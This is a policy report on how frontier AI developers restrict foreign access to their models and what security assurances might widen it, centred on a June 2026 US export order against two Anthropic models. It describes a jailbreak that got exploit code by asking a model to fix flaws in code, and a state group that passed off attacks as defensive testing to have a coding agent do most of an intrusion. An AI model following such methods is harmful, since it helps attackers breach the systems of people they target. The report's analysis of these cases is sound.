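# Security assurances that could make frontier AI developers willing to serve more countries

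## Why AI developers withhold models from some countries

A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI models. These companies, called frontier developers, include the American firms Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). People in most countries can use their best models only as foreign customers, if at all.

American AI developers refuse users in certain countries, a practice called geoblocking. Anthropic also refuses companies whose owners are based in those countries, wherever the companies operate. For some of their strongest models, developers have picked the first users one organisation at a time, in what is called a selective preview.

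AI developers withhold models from some countries partly because of security concerns. A developer selling to an unfamiliar customer abroad may not know who will use the model, what they will do with it, or whether a rival will get a copy. An assurance is a commitment backed by evidence that someone else can check, with a consequence if it is broken. If customers and their governments could give good enough assurances, developers might serve places they now avoid. How many more places they would serve depends on what their security concerns are and how much of their refusal is due to those concerns.

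### Three ways to serve a customer abroad

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. So it matters a great deal where the weights are stored and who operates the machines.

The most cautious arrangement keeps the weights in the developer's own country. The customer's software sends requests over the internet through an API, the interface to a model that the developer or a cloud company runs, and receives answers without getting access to the weights. The developer can watch the requests, block some of them and close the account. The customer could still use the answers for harm, let someone else use the account, or collect answers in bulk to train a competing model.

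For customers who want their data processed nearer home, a cloud company can run the model in a data centre abroad. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes a choice between "global" service, which sends each request wherever there is spare capacity, and "regional" service, which keeps storage and processing inside a chosen region. Google Cloud offers regional service for Claude customers who need their data to stay in the US or the EU. The weights are stored in far fewer places than the service reaches. In early 2026 Microsoft sold Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in every country on its standard billing list except Belarus and Russia, but hosted it at only two locations, in the eastern United States and Sweden. Using a foreign cloud region carries every risk of offering the API, and it also puts the weights in a building that a thief or the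 host government could reach.

The customer could also run a copy of the model in its own data centre, which leaves the developer with the least control. Unless special hardware or contracts restore some of that control, the developer can no longer see the requests or switch the model off, and the weights are only as safe as the customer's security. *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht, calls weights in an unsecured data centre a substantial vulnerability and adds that many countries outside the US have not begun to think about securing theirs. Anthropic offers its most sensitive cyber capabilities only through its own service, a large cloud company or another firm's platform built on Claude. The closest it comes to customer hosting is a planned option in which the customer stores its own prompts and answers, and automated safety monitoring runs on them there, but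 the customer still does not host the model.

### Which countries the developers serve

Each of the three companies publishes a list of the places where it sells. OpenAI treats any country missing from its list as unsupported, and people who use the service from there may lose their accounts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, it also blocks users who pay with a method from an unsupported country.

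Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, as it stood in April 2026, and the June 2026 lists of supported countries for OpenAI's API and Google's Gemini API all omit China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria. The companies differ on other countries. Only Google serves Venezuela, and only OpenAI serves Afghanistan and Myanmar. OpenAI and Google both serve eleven countries that Anthropic does not: the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen.

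Security concerns probably don't explain all of these exclusions. Anthropic does not serve Ethiopia, but its two main rivals do. Companies can weigh the same risk differently, but a small market and the legal work of entering it would explain the difference just as well. When Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to 95 countries in 2023, VentureBeat noted that Canada was missing and that Google's chatbot at the time was also unavailable there. Security is an unlikely reason for two American companies to have left out Canada.

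Google also tells people in unlisted places to try the same API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. A country's absence from a list can therefore mean only that one product is unavailable through one channel. A country that wants better access should first find out whether that is the case or whether the restriction is broader.

### Selective previews and Project Glasswing

AI developers were releasing models selectively before the current worry about cyberattacks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it early with chosen partners because it feared automated propaganda. The best-documented recent case of selective release is Anthropic's.

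On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not make generally available. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser and a 27-year-old one in the security-focused system OpenBSD. Anthropic wanted defenders to have such a tool before attackers did, so it gave the model to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also set aside up to $100 million in free usage.

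Nearly all of the launch partners were American. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described most other countries as excluded, although the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model and Anthropic had offered the EU access after talks. OpenAI had limited access to its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in much the same way.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of the new organisations work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause catastrophic damage if attacked; for most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, but the announcement does not list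 those requirements. Business Today (2026) reported that India was among the countries. 5paisa's *India Among Countries Granted Access To Anthropic’s Advanced Cyber Security AI Model* gives a fuller but second-hand list, which adds Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries, along with NATO. If that list is right, most of the countries added are close American allies. It includes no country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, but it is incomplete because it names only 14 countries.

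In the same announcement Anthropic explained why it could not simply sell the model to everyone: neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with new safeguards, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company now thought them sufficient. Alongside it came Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and gave it first to Glasswing members as an upgrade. (Mythos Preview, the April model, and Mythos 5, the June one, are different models, though the names invite confusion.)

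The public still gets a guarded version of the strongest model, while vetted organisations get a less guarded one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* records that the company added Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product in August. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which had given security professionals lighter safeguards on less capable models, would later cover Mythos too. On 6 October, Anthropic gave the programme three tiers, and Glasswing's members began moving into the highest. On 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company opened the newest versions, Fable 5.2 to all users and Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a separate programme for biomedical researchers.

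The current conditions for cybersecurity work stand in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
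| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants at every tier must verify their identity, and organisations must supply a registration number. Unless they already hold an exemption, applicants must also let Anthropic keep their data, for 30 days by default, to look for misuse. The required security rises with the tier. Defense Access requires multi-factor login and access keys that are replaced at least every seven days, with stricter rules from 15 December. Red Team Access adds staff background checks, devices controlled by the organisation and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every Specialized Access application.

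These terms do not list eligible or ineligible countries. Access now depends on an application rather than an invitation, so a security team in Nairobi can read the terms and see what it would have to show, which it could not do with the April partner list. The team still cannot learn from the terms how often foreign applicants succeed.

### Diversion, misuse and espionage

The security fears behind these restrictions come in three kinds, and they call for different remedies.

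Diversion happens when an account, model or chip passes from an approved user to an unapproved one. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) described an ongoing example, in which companies from China and other blocked places were still getting Claude through subsidiaries incorporated in supported countries. Anthropic argued that the parent companies controlled these subsidiaries, and that the laws of the parents' home countries could compel the subsidiaries to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic named no firms and gave no numbers, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

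Misuse is harmful use of a model by someone who has access to it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which, by its account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude's coding agent to target roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the case in detail. The attackers disguised their requests as defensive security testing and used the model for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including scouting networks, finding and exploiting weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. They broke into a small number of their targets. The model also made up some findings, so the attackers had to check its output. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China at the time, but geoblocking had not kept the group out.

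Espionage here means a state or competitor stealing a model or its secrets, or covertly copying its abilities. There is more evidence of copying than of theft. Leicht cites multiple reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer some months behind the leaders, owes part of its success to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a company can recoup its research costs only until someone copies its model, it has a strong motive to restrict access, regardless of its views on cyberattacks. Leicht treats the theft of weights as a risk but gives no example of it.

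These risks overlap in practice, since a diverted account may be used to carry out an attack or copy a model. But they require different safeguards. Checking who owns a customer doesn't prevent theft from an honest customer's poorly secured data centre. Nor does securing the data centre stop an approved user from tricking the model into writing malware. A country that offers the wrong assurance will therefore spend money without addressing the developer's concern.

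### Reasons that no security assurance removes

A country that put all of these fears to rest might still not get the model. Leicht makes the best case for this, starting with computing power. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, so it wants every market it can enter. But a frontier model uses scarce chips for every answer, so new customers compete with existing ones for them. When Leicht's essay was written, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it was looking for room in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. When chips are that scarce, a new market has to justify the chips it uses, as well as the cost of complying with its laws and adapting products to its users. Small or heavily regulated markets are harder to justify, even if they are perfectly safe.

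Leicht expected scarcity to get worse, arguing that efficiency gains make last year's abilities cheap but do not make the next frontier model cheaper than the last. So far, prices have moved the other way. In April, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). The more capable Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, about a third as much. Price is an imperfect guide to scarcity, though. Anthropic still rations its top models on its larger personal plans, where Mythos and Fable together can use up to half of the weekly allowance before extra charges begin. The compute argument therefore still holds, but it is weaker than it was in May.

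Developers also withhold models because of local law or commercial choice. Anthropic cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as its reasons for blocking regions, and better security could fix only the last of these. Commercially, a developer may simply not have expanded to a country yet, which is perhaps all that happened with Canada.

Developers may also withhold models because of their home government's foreign policy. Leicht expects that once Washington has a formal role in deciding who gets frontier models, it will use that role for other ends. It might give American firms priority, as an earlier proposal called the GAIN Act would have done for American chips. Or it might use access as leverage in trade talks, as the Trump administration has done with intelligence sharing. A customer can then meet every security requirement and still lose access over a tariff dispute. Leicht still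 sees a use for assurances, because real fear of misuse prompts most restrictions, and urges countries that want to import models to secure their data centres. Leicht also suggests that allies offer cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access, a bargain about supply that would matter even without security fears.

### The developer and its government

Any assurance must therefore persuade the developer to sell and its government to allow the sale. For most of the industry's history only the developer's willingness mattered much, but that changed in June 2026. Early that month President Trump signed an executive order that, as Chatham House summarised it, asks developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, models the company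 had just decided to offer. A foreign organisation could satisfy Anthropic completely and still lose access overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access is a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances.

Anthropic has to consider theft, its reputation and its revenue, while the government is concerned about adversaries and perhaps leverage. A foreign bank can read Anthropic's tiers and prepare for them. But RUSI points out that the executive order applies to models above a classified threshold, so nobody outside can see the criterion or show that they meet it. RUSI also criticizes the companies, asking who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those denied access. Anthropic now publishes criteria, but it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity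 that breaks its policies. Refused applicants can apply again after seven days.

### Four questions to ask of any measure

Customer checks, monitoring, protected hosting and chip tracking are very different, but the same four questions distinguish strong versions of each from weak ones: what exactly someone claims, what evidence supports the claim, who can check that evidence, and what happens if the claim turns out to be false.

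Anthropic can verify some of the claims made by applicants for its Red Team Access better than others. For example, applicants claim that their staff have passed background checks and that their access keys expire within the permitted period. Anthropic mostly takes the first claim on trust, since the basic evidence is the organisation's own attestation. It checks the second directly, using a system that reads the account's settings and keeps the workspace inactive until they comply. Outsiders, such as the customer's own government, cannot check either claim. If a claim proves false, Anthropic can withdraw access, which stops further use but does not recover an exploit that the customer has already written.

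Developers also make claims to customers. When a customer asks Anthropic to process a request in a particular place, the API response includes a field, documented by Anthropic, that reports where the model ran. The claim is precise and appears in every such response, but it comes from Anthropic's own servers, and the customer can't use the field to confirm that it is true.

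## The June 2026 order against foreign access and how it was lifted

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and on 30 June it lifted the ban. The case is unusually well documented because reporters saw the letters that imposed and lifted it.

### From voluntary review to a ban

The government had only just chosen a milder approach. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to give federal agencies an advanced model up to 30 days before release, so the agencies could test its cyber abilities. Developers could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), lobbying reportedly cut the review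 period from 90 days to 30.

Anthropic gave the government an early look at Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and US and British officials helped test Fable's safeguards by attacking them before both models came out on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable's release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

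Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing an export control, a rule that requires government permission to send a technology to foreigners or share it with them. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. That included foreigners living in the US, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as an export (a "deemed export"). Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and according to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

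Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It left its older models running. Checking account holders' passports would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, so foreign staff can use a model without logging in to it.

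### The jailbreak behind the order

The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model found a number of vulnerabilities that way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

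Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the tests. If the result is right, an attacker could have got the same help from a free Chinese model as from the jailbreak.

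The next jailbreak might be worse, though. Anthropic itself wrote on 12 June that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. A government that takes this seriously has to judge the safeguards by their small failures rather than wait for the large one they are meant to prevent. The underlying disagreement between the two sides was over how much a small failure proves about the safeguards.

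### Who lost access and who kept it

Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some members of Project Glasswing kept Mythos Preview, the April model, because the order did not name it. Two firms, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed to reporters that they had kept it, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Both are American, so it is unclear whether any foreign member kept the model. Anthropic did not disclose how it decided who kept access.

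The best-known foreign organization denied access was ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had invited it into Glasswing after weeks of negotiation. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reports that ENISA met the company on a Thursday and learned the next day that it would not get access. Nothing in the reporting suggests that ENISA had failed a security test.

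The order also affected trusted American users, including the National Security Agency, which had been using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

### The two letters that restored access

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, allowed more than 100 approved organisations to use Mythos 5. All were American, and they included major companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. According to the letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length, Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations, so access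 now depended on a user's employer rather than their nationality. A French engineer at an American bank on the list could use Mythos 5, but a French bank could not.

The third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said that in exchange Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

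Anthropic says it also trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those that look dangerous. It says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but users' harmless coding and debugging requests now set it off more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The company also made four commitments to the US government:

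- **Testing before release.** Government evaluators get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards and help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- **Rapid sharing of information.** Anthropic notifies officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, lets them test the new safeguards, and shows them its threat reports before publication.
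- **Joint research.** Anthropic sets up teams to work on shared priorities and provides computing power for government testing.
- **A common industry standard.** Anthropic works with the government and its competitors on voluntary security and evaluation rules for all frontier developers. It has also begun drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a shared scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

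The classifier is the most solid assurance in the package because the claim about it is narrow and researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried the safeguards themselves. The commitments are looser. Anthropic gives no figure for the computing power, sets no deadline for notifying officials, and does not say who decides when a model is advanced enough to need early testing. Lutnick's threat to reimpose the controls still gives the commitments some force.

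Nobody outside the talks can tell how much any of this mattered. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US lifts export restrictions on Anthropic’s Fable 5 AI model*, report that calming White House fears about jailbreaks was the key to getting the order lifted. But The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets credited industry criticism and the worry that foreign rivals would catch up. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the order, and Chinese open models were starting to show similar cyber abilities.

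### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also limited a release that month, at the government's request but without a formal order. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6, in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna, and released it first to a small group of partners. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the administration approved the partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release in the following weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company didn't think the process was quite optimal.

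A request of this kind affects a foreign customer much as an export control does, since either way the customer waits until the US government is satisfied. But a request is harder to contest because it contains no legal grounds that a court or the customer's lawyers could examine.

### Whether nationality checks were a condition

Some commentators believed that Anthropic had to start checking its users' nationality to restore Fable 5. Intelligence Briefing's *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End* claims that the 12 June letter required these checks. HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it could collect citizenship data, "presumably in an effort to comply".

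The parties' own words do not suggest that the order was lifted in return for nationality checks. The June 12 letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence for access by foreign nationals. Checking users' nationality would have let Anthropic comply and keep serving Americans, but it couldn't do this, so it shut the models off. The June 30 letter removed the need to check. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes it as ending the licence requirement for transfers "including deemed export or deemed reexport", which are the transfers that depend on a user's nationality. Neither Anthropic's commitments nor Lutnick's reported conditions include a nationality check, and Fable 5 came back to users globally. Lutnick introduced the conditions with "among other things",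 as quoted in Asokan's *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (2026), so an unpublished term is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

The identity checks that caused the confusion are a separate policy. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* dates the change to 8 June, four days before the order, although the change took effect on 8 July. Anthropic had been working on age checks since December and had announced its verification contractor in April. One of its engineers said the update applied to a small subset of users and had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists government photo ID from most countries as acceptable, including driving licences, many of which do not show citizenship.

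### What foreign customers could have offered

All the published assurances went from Anthropic to the US government. According to the published record, neither asked a foreign customer or state for anything.

A foreign customer probably could not have offered any assurance that would have helped. The trigger was a weakness in a product that Anthropic sold to the public, and only Anthropic could fix it. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. A well-run German utility could have shown that it would not pass its account on, but that would not have stopped a stranger from using the same jailbreak. Once Anthropic fixed the weakness, customers in every country it serves got Fable 5 back without having to fill in a form.

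Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was slower to return. The licence requirement ended on 30 June, but Anthropic wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international Glasswing partners. ENISA got the model only in September, ten weeks after the end of an order that had lasted 18 days. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports months of wrangling over the nature and scope of the agency's access, which now covers defensive use only. That limit is the closest thing in this episode to an assurance from a foreign body, but it played no part in lifting the order. *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that even then ENISA could not yet use the newer Mythos 5.1.

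### Objections to the order

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two grounds given in the June 12 letter: a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that risk reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

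A larger difficulty is that foreign customers used Anthropic's models over the internet, so Anthropic had not sent anything abroad in the usual sense. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. If the department's new interpretation stands, serving foreign customers may be subject to export controls even when a model's weights stay in the United States.

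Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the order about a week later, so that case may never settle the question. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress from both parties had asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required public notice process, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, which a foreign government would also have wanted to know.

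Allies had their own objections. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and foreign AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. It adds that talk at the G7 of a "trusted partners" scheme for certain countries will deepen fears of a gap between countries with and without access.

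### The government's case

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Mayer Brown accepts that the feared risk from foreign military intelligence has a factual basis in the public record. The administration maintained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, the order followed a failed attempt to secure a voluntary withdrawal. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

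Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that, unlike a licence application, a private letter of this type did not require review by other departments. Asked about the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. This seems at odds with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment that would resolve the discrepancy.

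Kessler also told the committee that developers who ignored the review in the June executive order now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The threat gives developers a reason to cooperate, but it gives their foreign customers little assurance of continued access. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release, and Commerce still restricted the model three days after launch.

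## Checking who the customer is

The deal that ended the June 2026 order included no checks on foreign customers, but developers had begun running them on their own. These are usually called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term borrowed from banking, and they cover a customer's identity, ownership and purpose, both before and during service. They mainly address diversion. They do less to prevent misuse, because a correctly identified customer can still do harm, and almost nothing to prevent the theft of weights.

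### Identity papers, company numbers and sanctions lists

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). The user shows a physical government photo ID to a phone camera and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. Its contractor, Persona, which OpenAI also uses, collects and stores the images.

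A document check catches invented identities and anyone whose face doesn't match the passport, but it misses people who lend their real identity to someone else. It also shows very little about whom a person works for, since a Chinese or Canadian citizen may work for either a Canadian hospital or a Chinese arms maker.

An organisation must also give Anthropic its legal name, address and registration number. This excludes companies that don't exist, but shell companies have registration numbers too. Banks therefore also ask for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Anthropic's list of what an organisation should have ready does not include them. Anthropic can still ask, because its *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and their use of the service.

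Sanctions screening compares a customer's name with government lists of people and firms that others may not do business with. OpenAI has used Persona to compare new sign-ups with more than 100 sanctions and warning lists (Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*). Screening is quick and catches a listed firm that applies under its own name. It misses new companies set up by the people behind a listed firm, as well as firms that no government has listed, which include most companies in China.

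### Stated purpose and repeat checks

For riskier models, developers also ask what the customer wants to do with them. OpenAI asks this of organisations that apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for giving vetted security workers less restricted models. Under the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the applicant warrants that its answers are true and must report any material change in writing. A false answer is a material breach. OpenAI can then cut off access without a refund, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

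Those terms should deter a company that has a reputation to protect and assets within a court's reach, but they will not deter a state hacking group. The state group that misused Claude in 2025 claimed to be doing defensive testing, and a legitimate applicant would describe its work the same way.

A customer can also change after approval. Its staff may leave, or a company from a blocked country may buy it. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells ordinary users that the company occasionally asks for ID again to confirm that they are eligible. For a change of ownership, though, the terms rely mostly on the customer to speak up, and a customer that has just become ineligible has every reason not to. (Developers also look for suspicious behaviour in accounts they have already approved, which is a separate kind of check.)

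### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now also calls Daybreak, is the fullest working example of KYC for AI. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

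OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the three levels of access available in May handled a request for a working demonstration of a publicly known software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 service blocked the request or offered a safer substitute, such as a scanner that detects the flaw. For approved customers with trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to a smaller group, also wrote the code for running it against a live website.

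In August OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue for general defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as authorised test attacks. By the end of November, OpenAI was offering these combinations:

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
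| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue unlocks much less than Red. It mostly stops OpenAI's filters from blocking everyday defensive work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Red, completed 95.0%. So approving a Blue applicant who lied would do limited damage, at least on this measure, but a mistaken Red approval would be far more serious.

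Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for the Blue tier. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Organisations can apply for either tier, and governments have their own application form. OpenAI may ask organisations about their security work, their planned tasks and the workspace they will use.

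Approval then applies to that workspace. An administrator turns on access for particular staff or projects, and OpenAI forbids resale, use by outsiders and use in products for customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

An independent researcher therefore can't apply for reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest models, however good their documents are. This probably matters most in countries where freelancers and university staff, rather than large firms, do the security work.

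### Hardware keys for individual members

Checking identity at sign-up is of little use if someone else can take over the account afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a setting that turns off both passwords and account recovery by email or text message, and shortens login sessions. From 1 June 2026 OpenAI required it of individual members who used its most capable and permissive cyber models. They signed in with a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces a password and could at that stage be stored in software.

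On 1 September OpenAI began requiring individual members to have a hardware-backed passkey, which stays on a physical security key and can't be copied to another device. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Existing members had until 1 October to comply. When a member registers a key, OpenAI checks signed information that the key sends about its model. If a member turns off the security setting or no longer has a qualifying key on the account, OpenAI can withdraw approval, and the member has to verify their identity again.

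The FIDO Alliance, which sets the standards for these keys, argues in *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* that the keys make compromised accounts much harder and more expensive to create and resell. That seems right for stolen accounts. But a verified member who is willing to share access already has the key, so the requirement does much less to prevent resale by members.

OpenAI can check an individual's key directly, but under the rules it announced in the spring, an organisation could instead attest that its staff sign-in resisted phishing. An individual limited to Blue therefore faced a stricter check than a company with access to a more dangerous model. OpenAI has since narrowed this gap for GPT-6 Cyber by verifying an organisation's security setup before granting access.

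The checks also turn away honest people. OpenAI admits that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' Blue access, and those members had to reapply with no guarantee of success. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a member since April describes passing Persona's identity check on a new account and then reading that the account might be ineligible. This is one person's story, and nobody has published a refusal rate. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it, so a refused applicant may not know what to fix.

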